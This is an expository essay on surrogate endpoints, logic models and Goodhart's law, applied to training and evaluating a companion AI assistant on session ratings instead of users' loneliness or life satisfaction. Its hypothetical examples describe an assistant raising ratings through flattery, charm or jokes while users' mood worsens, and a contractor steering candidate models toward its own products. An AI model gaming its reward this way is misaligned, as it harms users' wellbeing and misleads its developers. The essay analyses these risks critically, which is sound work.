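# Proximal and Distal Measures as Targets for AI: The Surrogate-Endpoint Problem

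## Proximal and distal measures of what an AI system does

A proximal measure records something that an intervention changes early and directly, such as a rating at the end of a session. A distal outcome is the later result that the intervention is meant to produce, such as survival, lasting skill or satisfaction with life. Medicine, education and social policy have used this distinction for decades because distal outcomes are slow and expensive to observe. AI developers now face the same choice of measure when they train a system and again when they evaluate it. In either case, the measure they tie the system's objective to is its *anchor*.

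A proximal measure that is quick to obtain may improve while the outcome that matters stays the same or gets worse. Laying out the steps between the measure and the outcome helps show where the two could diverge.

### A logic model for an AI assistant

Evaluators draw these steps as a *logic model*, a diagram of how a program should lead from its activities to its final goal. Kneale, Thomas and Harris (2015), in *Developing and Optimising the Use of Logic Models in Systematic Reviews*, trace the device to the late 1960s. The diagram starts on the left with activities, which are what the program does with its staff and money. These lead to outputs, the direct products of the activities, such as lessons given or meals served. The outputs lead to outcomes, which are short-term, intermediate and long-term changes in people. University of Wisconsin Extension's *Chain of Outcomes* gives the example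 of a nutrition program for the elderly. The participants learn about the risks of food contamination, then they cool their food more safely, then fewer of them fall ill. The chain could continue to lower health costs and a better quality of life, so where it ends is partly the choice of whoever draws it.

Suppose a company offers a general-purpose AI assistant that people use for advice and companionship. The assistant's chain might look like this.

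| Stage | In the example | When one can measure it | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | The model processes the user's message | At once | The wording of the message |
| Output | The reply | At once | Chance in how the model generates text |
| Short-term outcome | Satisfaction, recorded as a session rating | Minutes | Tone, expectations |
| Intermediate outcome | Mood over the week, and reliance on the assistant | Weeks | Work, sleep, illness |
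| Long-term outcome | Loneliness | Months | Friendships, moving house, bereavement |
| Final outcome | Life satisfaction | Years | Health, income, family |

Each step down the table is a hypothesis, and some are less certain than others. Reliance on the assistant could reduce loneliness if the assistant encourages its user to call a friend, or increase it if the conversations replace those with the friend. A bare logic model has the same arrow in both cases. De Silva, Breuer and colleagues (2014), in *Theory of Change*, make a similar objection to logic models, which they say set out activities and outcomes in a rigid line without explaining the links. They prefer the theory of change, which requires the planner to give a reason for each link and an indicator for each step. The rating at the top of the assistant's chain measures the user's satisfaction but has no effect on anyone's mood,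 and a reply can change the rating without changing any later step.

### Two meanings of "proximal"

Writers on evaluation use "proximal" to mean either early or close in content, and often confuse the two. University of Wisconsin Extension lists it as another word for short-term. In *Beyond intervention into daily life*, a review of trials of communication therapies for young autistic children, Carruthers, Pickles and colleagues (2020) call a measure proximal if its items overlap heavily with what the therapy taught, and distal if it covers something related but broader. In *From Classification to Causality*, Lewis, Klasnja and colleagues (2018) define the proximal outcome by its place in the causal pathway, as the most immediate observable result. That result is usually both early and close in content, which may be why the confusion persists.

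A measure can easily be proximal in time but distal in content, or vice versa. If the company asks a user a year later whether the assistant's tips for job interviews were useful, the measure is late but close in content. If it asks about life satisfaction five minutes after a session, the measure is early but broad. An early measure misses whether effects later fade or reverse, while a measure close in content can miss that people improved only at what they practised.

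Carruthers and colleagues also distinguish measures by setting. A *context-bound* measure repeats the conditions of the therapy, with the same adult and the same toys, while a *generalised* one changes them. An assistant that infers its user's cheerfulness from the user's messages is relying on a context-bound measure, which may not show how cheerful that person is at dinner with the family. How close a measure is in content to the therapy also makes a considerable difference to what trials find. *Effectiveness of Responsivity Intervention Strategies on Prelinguistic and Language Outcomes* reports an analysis by Yoder and colleagues that put the probability of an effect on autistic children's social communication at 63% for proximal measures and 39% for distal ones. Still, Carruthers and colleagues found nine trials that showed initial learning and also tested for it in a different context,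 and eight of them showed at least some transfer.

In the assistant's chain the two senses happen to coincide, since loneliness and life satisfaction are both later and broader than a session rating. Session ratings can therefore rise without any improvement in loneliness or life satisfaction, either because those outcomes come later or because they are broader.

### Responsiveness and the size of a trial

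The attraction of proximal measures is their *responsiveness*, which is how readily a measure registers a real change. Simple arithmetic shows what it is worth. Suppose an evaluator gives one group the new assistant and another group the old one, and compares their average scores. Let *d* be the true difference between the averages, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for the number of people each group needs:

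n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² / d²

Here z₁ depends on the risk of a false alarm that the evaluator will accept, and z₂ on the power, the chance of detecting an effect that exists. By convention the test is two-sided at 5%, which makes z₁ 1.96, and the power is 80%, which makes z₂ 0.84. The sum is 2.80, its square is 7.84, and twice that is 15.68. Each arm therefore needs about 15.68/d² people. (Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, rounds the constant to 16 for crude estimates.)

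If the new assistant raises session ratings by 0.5 standard deviations, a trial needs only 63 people per arm, and the evaluator of a busy product can have the result within an hour. If it raises life satisfaction by 0.05 standard deviations, a tenth as much, the trial needs about 6,300 people per arm, a hundred times as many. The evaluator must also follow these people for years, and if a third of them drop out, the trial has to recruit about 9,400 per arm to finish with 6,300. By the time the trial ends, the company will have replaced the model several times. Yet an effect of 0.05 could matter a good deal in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

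A measure can move more than the thing it measures, so a large movement is not reliable evidence that the measure is good. The group behind COSMIN, a set of standards for health questionnaires, made this argument in a reply printed with Angst (2011), *The new COSMIN guidelines confront traditional concepts of responsiveness*. If a treatment should have a moderate effect, and three questionnaires on the same construct show effects of 0.80, 0.40 and 0.15, many researchers would call the first the most responsive. The COSMIN group would choose the second, because the first seems to show change in people who have not changed. Angst objects on practical grounds that something like pain has no gold standard to reveal the true change, so clinicians can only compare how far two instruments move in the same patients. Both points apply to session ratings. Nobody has an independent measure of how much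 good a session did, and a rise of half a standard deviation may reflect only a friendlier tone.

Product teams call responsiveness *sensitivity*, and they measure it in the way that COSMIN distrusts. In *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2023), one measure of a metric's sensitivity is the share of past experiments in which it moved by a statistically significant amount, whatever the reason. A separate score measures how well the metric tracks the company's *north star metric*, the outcome that the company ultimately wants. Across 70 metrics and more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system, more sensitive metrics tended to correlate less with the later value of the north star. The north star's own early value was the least sensitive metric and the best predictor of its later value.

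This trade-off can be managed. By weighting several metrics together, Zito and colleagues found proxies that were eight times as sensitive as the north star and consistently moved in the same direction. But they could do so only because they had later results to check against, and those came from the last week of each experiment. The choice of north star also matters. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) names customer conversions and user retention as typical ones. On the assistant's chain, retention belongs beside weekly reliance, well short of any outcome that users would consider the purpose of using the assistant, so a company could track retention perfectly and still know nothing about users' loneliness.

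### The evaluators' case for measuring early

Some evaluators choose the early measure on purpose and have a serious argument for it. Madan, Kumar and colleagues (2020) developed that argument in *SEEP-CI* after working on REACHOUT, a research program to improve the work of community health workers in six countries in Africa and Asia. The possible benefits were spread thinly over many illnesses, and each country ran the program differently. An outbreak or an economic crisis could hide any effect on deaths. Better-trained workers might refer more patients to a clinic that had no medicine, and the program would look like a failure even though it had improved referrals. A conventional trial measuring the outcomes that decision-makers care about would have needed an impractically large sample.

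They propose that the evaluator run a randomized trial whose primary outcome is a proximal one on the causal path to the distal goal. For a course in antenatal care, that would be the number of people who attend, or their knowledge of warning signs, rather than newborn health. The evaluator then works out how large a health gain would justify the cost. If a course costs $100,000 and the country will pay $1,000 to save one year of healthy life, the course must save at least 100 such years. Finally, the decision-maker makes an explicit judgment, using published evidence and expert opinion, about whether the measured gain in knowledge could plausibly produce a health gain that large.

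The method makes the assumptions visible to critics, and evaluators can still collect distal data as well. Madan and colleagues concede that they have not yet used it from the start of a study and that its steps reflect their own views. The step that matters for AI is the last one, the inference from knowledge to newborns' health, which needs evidence from outside the trial that the method does not supply. A company that adopts session ratings on the same reasoning should explain what higher ratings lead to.

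Programs also have to decide at what point they stop measuring outcomes and accepting responsibility for them. De Silva and colleagues call this point the *ceiling of accountability*. In their example, a mental health project is responsible for the patients it treats, but not for the level of illness in the wider population, which it cannot change alone. *Lessons from a theory of change-driven evaluation* describes a portfolio of mental health projects whose evaluators set the ceiling just below "Scale-Up", because few of the projects would receive the money to expand.

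This is a reasonable rule for assigning blame but a poor guide to what is happening in the world, because harm beyond the line doesn't appear in the program's records. A company that logs ratings and weekly visits has put loneliness above its ceiling, perhaps without anyone deciding to. If its assistant makes people lonelier, its dashboards may not show any change.

### From measure to training signal

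A *surrogate endpoint* is a proximal measure that takes the place of the outcome in a medical trial. *Utilizing surrogate endpoints in clinical research* (2026) defines it as a substitute for direct measures of how a patient feels, functions or survives. In vaccine trials, for example, antibody levels often stand in for protection against disease. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (2024) reports that between 17% and 78% of trials have a surrogate as a primary outcome, depending on the field and the definition, and that such trials are often too small and short to reveal much about harms. A surrogate that correlates with the outcome is not necessarily a safe substitute. In the worst case, called the *surrogate paradox*, a treatment improves a surrogate that correlates with better outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse.

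*Goodhart's law* describes a different hazard. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. In the broader version common today, a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people make it a target. Session ratings may be a decent guide to helpfulness until somebody tries to raise them. Flattery will then raise them as well as help does, and it may be easier to produce. How far the measure drifts depends on the *optimization pressure*, which is how hard and how widely the process searches for ways to raise the measure.

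Training an AI model on a reward is a search of this kind. The model receives a prompt and generates several replies, and a scoring rule gives each reply a number, the reward. The reward may come from a user's rating, but human ratings are scarce, so developers often train a second model, the *reward model*, on past ratings to predict the score people would give. An algorithm then adjusts the first model's internal parameters to make replies with above-average scores more probable and replies with below-average scores less probable. The cycle repeats over many prompts. In symbols, if x is a prompt, y a reply and r(x, y) its reward, training raises the average of r(x, y) over the replies the model tends to give. Effects on the user's week or life are part of this procedure only if somebody has built them into r.

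Life satisfaction after five years is hard to use as a training signal. It is a single number that arrives after thousands of replies and also reflects work, marriage and health, so no one could say which replies deserve the credit. A session rating arrives within minutes and applies to one conversation. Training therefore favors responsive measures even more strongly than evaluation does. Product experiments add a slower form of optimization. Zito and colleagues describe a standard routine in which a team tests a change for one or two weeks and takes it to a launch review if the metrics look promising. After a few years of this, the product consists largely of changes that improved those metrics.

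Madan and colleagues would measure the trainees' knowledge to decide whether to pay for the antenatal course. An AI developer does something close to rewriting the course thousands of times and keeping each change that raises the test score. The evaluators' case for early measures was never meant to cover this use. This raises the question of whether tying AI systems to responsive proximal measures tends to weaken the link between those measures and the distal outcomes they stand for. If it does, a second question is how distal a measure developers can use before it becomes too slow to be practical.

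## When a proximal measure can stand in for a distal outcome

Statisticians have studied since the 1980s what conditions a proximal measure must meet before a trial can use it in place of the distal outcome. They developed these conditions for medical trials, which compare treatments but don't train anything on the result. The conditions are therefore a minimum for AI, where developers may also train on the measure. If session ratings mislead a company that is only comparing two assistants, they are unlikely to work better as a training target.

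### The Prentice criterion

In the 1980s researchers tended to call a measure a surrogate if it correlated well with the outcome and had a plausible biological link to it. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter definition: a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. To make this usable, Prentice turned it into a condition on the data. Let Z be the treatment a person receives, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. Then

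P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

The left side is the distribution of outcomes among people who share both a surrogate value and a treatment. The right side is the distribution among everyone with that surrogate value, whatever their treatment. If the two are equal, then once we know someone's surrogate value, learning which treatment they had tells us nothing more about their outcome. The surrogate must also carry some information about the outcome, so P(T | S) must differ from P(T). (Prentice stated both conditions for the rate of deaths or illnesses at each moment of a trial, given the surrogate's history up to then.)

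Prentice's criterion is hard to meet. Prentice's main example was a plan to judge breast cancer screening by diagnoses of advanced cancer, which come sooner than deaths. Women without such a diagnosis would need to have the same risk of dying from breast cancer whether or not they had been screened, so "advanced" has to include nearly every dangerous tumor. Women with the diagnosis would also need to have the same risk in both groups, so the category has to be narrow enough that early detection makes no difference within it. A definition broad enough to meet the first condition may well be too broad to meet the second.

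Whether a measure meets the criterion also depends on which treatments the trial compares, so no measure is a good surrogate in general. Prentice noted that blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease in a trial comparing blood pressure drugs, but hardly in one comparing cholesterol drugs.

The criterion is even harder to check. The usual method is to run a trial that records both measures, then see whether the treatment still predicts the outcome after adjustment for the surrogate. A small trial may fail to detect a remaining effect even if there is one. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* that randomization makes the two groups alike at the start, but the surrogate is measured afterwards, so people with the same surrogate value in the two groups may differ in other ways. The check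 also requires data on the outcome itself, which makes the surrogate unnecessary for that trial.

A measure that meets the Prentice criterion can still mislead. *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* shows that the criterion supports an inference in one direction only: if the treatment affects the outcome, it also affects the surrogate. The converse can fail. Suppose an assistant affects life satisfaction only through what the session rating records. Users who give four or five stars do equally well, and users who give one star lose a point of life satisfaction. Everyone gives the old assistant four stars, while 90% give the new one five and 10% give it one. The average rating rises from 4 to 4.6, but average life satisfaction falls by 0.1. This could not happen with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating, and Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) note that Prentice's conditions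 match the original definition of a surrogate only for yes-or-no measures.

### Why correlation is not enough

Fleming and DeMets (1996) wrote in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* that "a correlate does not a surrogate make." The treatment's effect on the surrogate must predict its effect on the outcome, and they drew four causal diagrams in which it does not. First, the surrogate may accompany the disease without lying on the causal path to harm. Second, the disease may cause harm by several paths, and the treatment may block only the one through the surrogate. Third, the treatment may work by a path that bypasses the surrogate, so that a useful treatment looks useless. Fourth, and most important in their view, the treatment may have unintended effects unrelated to the disease. Even a surrogate on the only path to harm can mislead if the treatment changes it too little or too briefly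 to affect the outcome.

A reader might conclude that these problems afflict only weak correlations. Baker and Kramer (2003), in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make*, showed with a simple graph that they do not. Put the surrogate on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical one. If the two correlate perfectly within each group of a trial, then everyone in the control group falls on one straight line and everyone in the treated group falls on another. But the two lines may have different slopes. With an assistant's ratings and its users' mood the graph might contain these lines:

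| Group | Line | Average rating | Average mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old assistant | mood = 2 × rating | 3 | 6 |
| New assistant | mood = 1 × rating | 4 | 4 |

On the graph, the height of a group's line at its average rating shows the group's average mood. The new assistant's group has higher ratings but worse moods, even though rating predicts mood without error within each group. The new assistant's line would be flatter if its charm doubled each session's rating, from 2 to 4 for example, without affecting anyone's mood.

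Baker and Kramer use the example of bowel polyps. Most bowel cancers seem to grow from polyps, but only some polyps are dangerous. Suppose 40 of 100 untreated people have a polyp, and 10 of those 40 have a dangerous one. A drug that cleared 20 of the harmless polyps would halve the number of people with polyps but prevent no cancers. If it also caused two more dangerous polyps, cancers would rise even though the surrogate, the number of people with polyps, had improved.

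On this graph, the Prentice criterion means that the two lines coincide. If they don't, an evaluator could still use the proximal measure by predicting each line from earlier trials. Baker and Kramer thought this would seldom work, because the estimates are noisy and each new treatment is likely to have its own line.

### Association across individuals and across trials

The correlation within a group is an *individual-level association*, in which people with better surrogate values have better outcomes. Predicting a treatment's effect on the outcome requires a *trial-level association*, in which treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes a case where the individual-level association was strong but the trial-level association was weak. Some breast cancer patients take drugs before surgery,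 and the surgeon sometimes finds no cancer left. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with no cancer left relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But a treatment's effect on the share of patients with no cancer left at surgery explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse and death.

To estimate a trial-level association, an analyst needs many randomized trials that measured both things. For each trial i, let ΔSᵢ be the treatment's effect on the surrogate and ΔTᵢ its effect on the outcome. Each trial is then one point on a graph, and the analyst fits a line through the points:

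ΔTᵢ = γ₀ + γ₁ΔSᵢ + eᵢ

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in ΔT that the line accounts for, or 1 − Var(e)/Var(ΔT). It ranges from 0, where the effect on the surrogate doesn't help predict the effect on the outcome, to 1, where it predicts that effect exactly. Buyse and colleagues (2000) developed the full method partly because many found Prentice's criteria too stringent and hard to check. It uses individual patients' records, separates real differences between trials from chance, and can also use the control group's surrogate values to predict the effect on the outcome.

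Some surrogates do well on this test. In eight trials of a drug for early HER2-positive breast cancer, the effect of treatment on the time patients lived without relapse correlated strongly with its effect on survival (trial-level R² of 0.85). It took about six years for a fifth of the patients to relapse or die, and about 13 years for a fifth to die, so a trial using the surrogate could finish in roughly half the time.

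A high R² can also fall in later trials. In advanced bowel cancer, the time before the disease progressed had an R² of 0.98 with survival across ten early trials, but 0.46 across 22 later ones. Buyse, Saad and colleagues link the fall to the growing number of effective drugs available after progression. They think the most important reason for a gap between the two levels is that doctors act on the surrogate. If patients who respond poorly then receive stronger drugs, those who started on the worse treatment may survive as long as those who started on the better one. Session ratings could become less predictive of later outcomes in the same way if a company offers dissatisfied users a human adviser.

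*Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) describes the many-trials method as the gold standard for evaluating surrogates, though in its usual form it handles only one surrogate at a time. Each trial yields only estimates of the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome, and *Bias in Meta-Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials* (2025) shows, by theory and simulation, that errors in these estimates can make a surrogate look better than it is. One way this can happen is that both estimates come from the same people. If healthier patients land in the treated group by chance, both effects look larger, so the estimates can be correlated across trials for reasons unrelated to the treatment. The paper also re-examines trials of ovarian cancer screening and concludes that they provide little evidence about whether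 late-stage diagnoses are a good surrogate for deaths.

### Three routes to the surrogate paradox

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele described three ways in which the surrogate paradox can come about, which Shafie Khorassani and colleagues summarize.

A proximal measure can mislead when the treatment also has an opposing direct effect, meaning one that changes the distal outcome without passing through the measure. Suppose a friendlier assistant raises satisfaction with a session by 0.5 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of satisfaction improves mood by 0.4. The assistant then improves mood by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 through satisfaction. If users also stay up later to talk to it, and the lost sleep lowers their mood by 0.30, the total effect is −0.10, even though greater satisfaction does improve their mood.

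A surrogate can also mislead because of confounding, in which something else produces the link between surrogate and outcome. Cheerful users might give four stars on average and rate their life satisfaction at 8 out of 10, while unhappy users give two stars and rate theirs at 4. Across the two groups, more stars go with higher life satisfaction. But suppose that within either group, whatever earns an extra star (flattery, for example) lowers life satisfaction by half a point. An assistant that earns an extra star from everyone would then lower everyone's life satisfaction by half a point, even without a separate side effect.

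The remaining route is less obvious, because it requires neither a side effect nor confounding. A treatment may improve the surrogate in some people while the surrogate matters to others. Suppose a company gives its assistant a jokier manner. Score a user's satisfaction as 1 or 0, and mood as 1 for good and 0 for low. The users fall into three groups:

| Share of users | Effect of the jokes on satisfaction | Effect of satisfaction on mood | Effect of the jokes on mood |
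|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 30% | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Average | +0.10 | +0.60 | −0.30 |

The largest group enjoys the jokes, but a satisfying session doesn't affect their mood. Another 30% find the jokes glib and leave dissatisfied and in low spirits, when a satisfying session would have left them in good spirits. The jokes don't change the satisfaction or mood of the rest. The last column is the product of the two before it, since the jokes affect mood only through satisfaction. The averages are therefore 0.4 − 0.3 = +0.10 for satisfaction, 0.3 + 0.3 = +0.60 for the effect of satisfaction on mood, and −0.30 for mood.

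Multiplying the first two averages gives +0.06, which has the wrong sign. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, and here the covariance is −0.36 because the jokes please the people for whom pleasure matters least. Data from the old version might not reveal this problem. Suppose that before the change the 40% were dissatisfied and in low spirits, and everyone else was satisfied and in good spirits, so satisfaction and mood matched perfectly. After the change, 70% of users are satisfied, up from 60%, but only 30% are in good spirits, down from 60%.

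A trial that recorded both measures would expose the problem, since under the new version fewer than half of the satisfied users are in good spirits. But it could not sort people into the three groups, because each user meets only one version and nobody can observe how the other would have affected them. Because of this uncertainty, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, consider a range of ways the unseen results could fit with the seen ones, and choose the version of the surrogate that best predicts individual effects in the worst case. If the data allow the surrogate and the outcome to move in opposite directions, the method shrinks the surrogate's weight toward zero. This caution makes its predictions weaker when the surrogate was in fact sound.

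*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* also recounts how VanderWeele turned the three routes into questions that researchers can ask before using a surrogate. Could the treatment harm the outcome directly? Could confounding explain the association between the surrogate and the outcome? Could the treatment change the surrogate in some people while the surrogate affects the outcome in others? If the answer to each is "probably not", researchers can be more confident in the surrogate. The answers are matters of judgment, and VanderWeele considered evidence from many trials the best protection against being misled.

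### Estimating the risk in a new study

Researchers mostly want surrogates for studies that will never measure the outcome, so they can't check directly for the paradox in those studies. With enough earlier trials, they can estimate its probability. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues build on a method by Elliott and others that treats each past trial's effects on the surrogate and the outcome as a draw from a two-dimensional normal distribution. Suppose that in past trials the effect on the surrogate averaged 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the effect on the outcome averaged 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the two effects correlated at 0.6. If a large new trial finds an effect of 0.20 on the surrogate, the predicted effect on the outcome is 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.04, which leaves about an 11% chance of harm. The chance would fall to about 5% if the effect on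 the surrogate were 0.25, and to about 2% if it were 0.30. The risk therefore depends on the size of the effects as well as their correlation, and even a strong correlation leaves some risk if the usual benefit is close to zero.

Often there is only one earlier study. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, ask how different the new study would have to be for the treatment to do harm. From the earlier study they estimate two curves, μ₁(s) and μ₀(s), which give the average outcome at each surrogate value s for treated and untreated people. If both curves still held in the new study, the treatment's effect on the outcome there would be

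Δ = average of μ₁(S) over the treated − average of μ₀(S) over the untreated

Most earlier methods assume that the curves hold. Hsiao and colleagues instead generate several hundred random pairs of curves that deviate from the originals by a controlled amount, and calculate Δ for each pair from the new study's surrogate values. The *resilience probability* is the share of pairs with Δ below zero. The name is misleading because a high value means that the paradox is likely, and Hsiao and colleagues themselves at one point treat a low value as the bad sign. They also report a *resilience bound*, a value that most of the simulated effects exceed (90% in their example), and a *resilience set*, which contains all the amounts of deviation for which that bound is at least zero.

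Their example uses two HIV trials. The surrogate is the change in a patient's count of CD4 immune cells over 24 weeks, and the outcome is the change in the amount of virus in the blood. The resilience probability is 1.4%, which is reassuring. But the analysts chose how far the curves could stray, and the bound becomes negative at a larger value they also consider. One earlier study isn't enough to determine which value is right. The example also doesn't use a distal outcome, since the amount of virus is itself one of the surrogates for AIDS and death that Fleming and DeMets discuss.

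*A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) replaces that choice with an estimate of how much the curves varied across several earlier studies. In one simulation with ten earlier studies, the true risk was 7.8% and the method's average estimate was 8.2%. When limited to straight lines, the method estimated the risk at 84%, so the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curves.

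Hsiao and Parast also applied the method to data from clinical trials in schizophrenia, treating each psychiatrist's patients as a separate study and a short symptom questionnaire as the surrogate for a longer one. They held out one psychiatrist whose patients showed the paradox and one whose patients did not. The estimated risk of the paradox was 15% for the first and 2% for the second. They take this as support for the method, but both standard errors exceed 30 percentage points, so the correct ordering could easily be due to chance.

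All of this work assumes that the link between surrogate and outcome may change from one study to the next, but only in ways and by amounts that the analyst has specified or earlier studies have shown. The new study cannot test this assumption because it records no outcomes. The assumption may fail for a treatment that acts in a new way.

### What a session rating would have to satisfy

Suppose the company with the AI assistant wants to judge a new version by its session ratings instead of by its users' loneliness six months later. The Prentice criterion would require users who gave the new version four stars to have the same distribution of loneliness at six months as users who gave the old version four stars, and likewise for every other rating. A warmer tone could violate this condition by raising some sessions from three stars to four without making them more helpful.

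To estimate a trial-level association, the company would need perhaps twenty randomized comparisons between versions, each measuring ratings and later loneliness. Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations requires 6,300 people per arm, so the company would have to follow about 250,000 users for six months. A company with hundreds of millions of users could do this. The comparisons would have to include the kinds of changes the company plans to make, since a high R² among improvements in factual accuracy would be little evidence about changes in personality. The company would also have to record any help it gave dissatisfied users, because that help could hide a difference between versions.

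Answering VanderWeele's questions requires other data. To look for an opposing direct effect, the company could ask users about sleep and time with friends, which a rating doesn't cover. To deal with confounding, it would have to look at what happens to the same kinds of users when a randomized change moves their ratings, rather than rely on the fact that happy users give more stars. To see whether the gains in ratings come from users who weren't lonely to begin with, it could report their results separately from those of users who were. Separate reporting would reveal the problem only if the company has recorded which users belong to the groups that differ.

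A resilience analysis would require the least new data from the company, because it can start from a single earlier study that measured both ratings and loneliness. The company would still have to specify how much the link between the two might change from one version to the next. It could estimate this from past versions if the new one differed from them in the same sorts of ways as they differed from each other. Past versions would be a poor guide if the company had trained the new one harder to earn high ratings.

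## What optimization does to an imperfect measure

The conditions for a good surrogate concern treatments that already exist, but a developer who trains an assistant on session ratings uses those ratings to shape how the assistant behaves. A strong correlation between ratings and helpfulness describes only the replies users have seen so far. If few of those replies were flattering, the correlation will be a poor guide once training has made flattery common.

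### Four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which optimization can break the link between a measure and a goal. In its setup, a regulator cannot observe the goal G, so it keeps only the options that score above some threshold on a measure M. Here the regulator is the company, the options are possible versions of its assistant, and M is the average session rating.

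*Regressional* failure comes from noise. A version's rating depends on its quality, but also on which users happened to try it and their mood. The highest-rated version is probably both better and luckier than average, so its true quality is lower than its rating suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure.

*Extremal* failure arises because very high values of the measure lie outside the range anyone has studied. The company may have fitted too simple a model. For example, if slightly warmer versions of its assistant tend to give better advice, an analyst might fit a straight line that may be accurate for ordinary warmth but badly wrong for an assistant that praises everything its user writes. Alternatively, the relationship itself may change at some point. Better advice may be the usual reason a rating rises from three stars to four, but close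 to five stars, when the advice is already good, charm may be the only way to raise it further.

Both of these failures can occur when the regulator merely selects among existing options. *Causal* failure requires an intervention. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills, and then builds so many that they slow the wind. The company could intervene on its ratings in several ways:

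- It could manipulate the measure directly, by asking for a rating only after a user has thanked the assistant.
- It could act on an intermediate step. If good advice puts users in good spirits, and good spirits lead to high ratings, then jokes can raise the ratings without any better advice.
- It could act on a shared cause. Plain language might improve both the advice and the rating. Once every version uses the plainest possible language, ratings differ only for other reasons and no longer indicate which version gives the best advice.

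The last of these has done no harm, since advice and ratings both improved. It only makes further selection on ratings less useful.

*Adversarial* failure involves another party with its own aims. The usual example is a possibly untrue story about colonial India, where the British offered a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. A product team with a bonus for high ratings might steer frustrated users away from the rating screen. The other party can also act before the selection. Suppose a contractor supplies the company with candidate versions and makes the most charming ones recommend the contractor's other products. When the company picks those versions for their high ratings, it also selects the recommendations the contractor wanted. Training on ratings resembles the cobra bounty because it pushes the model toward anything that raises ratings, including causes the company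 overlooked.

These mechanisms often occur together but need different remedies. For example, averaging ratings from more users reduces the effect of chance, but not the effect of flattery.

### Normal errors

The simplest mathematical model of all this is

M = G + ξ

where ξ is the error, the difference between measure and goal. Suppose that G and ξ vary independently across possible versions of the assistant, that both follow a normal distribution, and that they have the same variance. Then on average half of any apparent gain is real. If a version's rating is 2 points above the mean, we should expect its quality to be 1 point above the mean, with luck or charm supplying the rest.

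Suppose both standard deviations are 1 and the company chooses the best-rated of 100 versions. The winner's rating will be about 3.5 points above the mean, and its quality about 1.8 points above. If the company could observe quality directly, it could find a version about 2.5 points above the mean. With 10,000 versions, the winner's rating will be about 5.4 points above the mean and its quality about 2.7. Searching more versions widens the gap between rating and quality, but quality still improves.

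Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend this to errors that depend on the goal. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error, and c their covariance. The real share of a large apparent gain is then

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With equal variances and no covariance, this is one half, as above. If the error has four times the variance of the goal, it is one fifth. The numerator, a + c, is also the covariance between the goal and the measure. So with normal distributions, a measure that initially correlates positively with the goal never becomes harmful, however hard anyone optimizes it. Its correlation with the goal shrinks toward zero among the top-scoring options, because their scores are too close together to indicate much about quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign because the goal still keeps rising.

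### Heavy-tailed errors

Normally distributed errors are rarely extreme. Errors above six standard deviations are more than a million times rarer than errors above three. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, extreme errors are much more common. Under one of the example power laws in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), errors above twice a given size are only about six times rarer than errors above that size.

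They add such an error to a goal that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. As selection on the measure becomes stricter, the average goal first rises from 0.5, then falls back toward 0.5. If a version scores 100, its quality accounts for at most 1 point, so at least 99 must come from error. An error that large is almost as likely for a bad version as for a good one, so selecting for enormous scores is little better than picking at random. Over part of the range, the measure even correlates negatively with the goal among the top options. A worse version needs a larger error to pass the selection threshold, and power-law errors that pass a threshold tend to overshoot it in proportion to their size. The worse versions that pass therefore tend to score higher.

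If the error is independent of the goal, selecting too strictly can at worst undo the earlier gains. The goal's average cannot fall below where it started, because a better option always needs less luck to pass any given threshold. The average can fall lower only if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors. In that case the expected goal falls without limit as selection becomes stricter, even though the average error is zero at every level of the goal.

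Majka and El-Mhamdi give another example, in which the goal is always positive and averages 1, and large errors occur mainly when the goal is close to zero. If b describes how quickly the tail of the error thins out and η is the smallest possible error, then among options scoring above a high threshold m the average goal is roughly

(η / m)^(b − 1)

With η = 1, b = 3 and m = 100, that is 0.0001. With a thinner tail (b = 4), it is 0.000001, so here the goal collapses faster when extreme errors are less common. The link between error and goal can therefore matter as much as the size of the errors.

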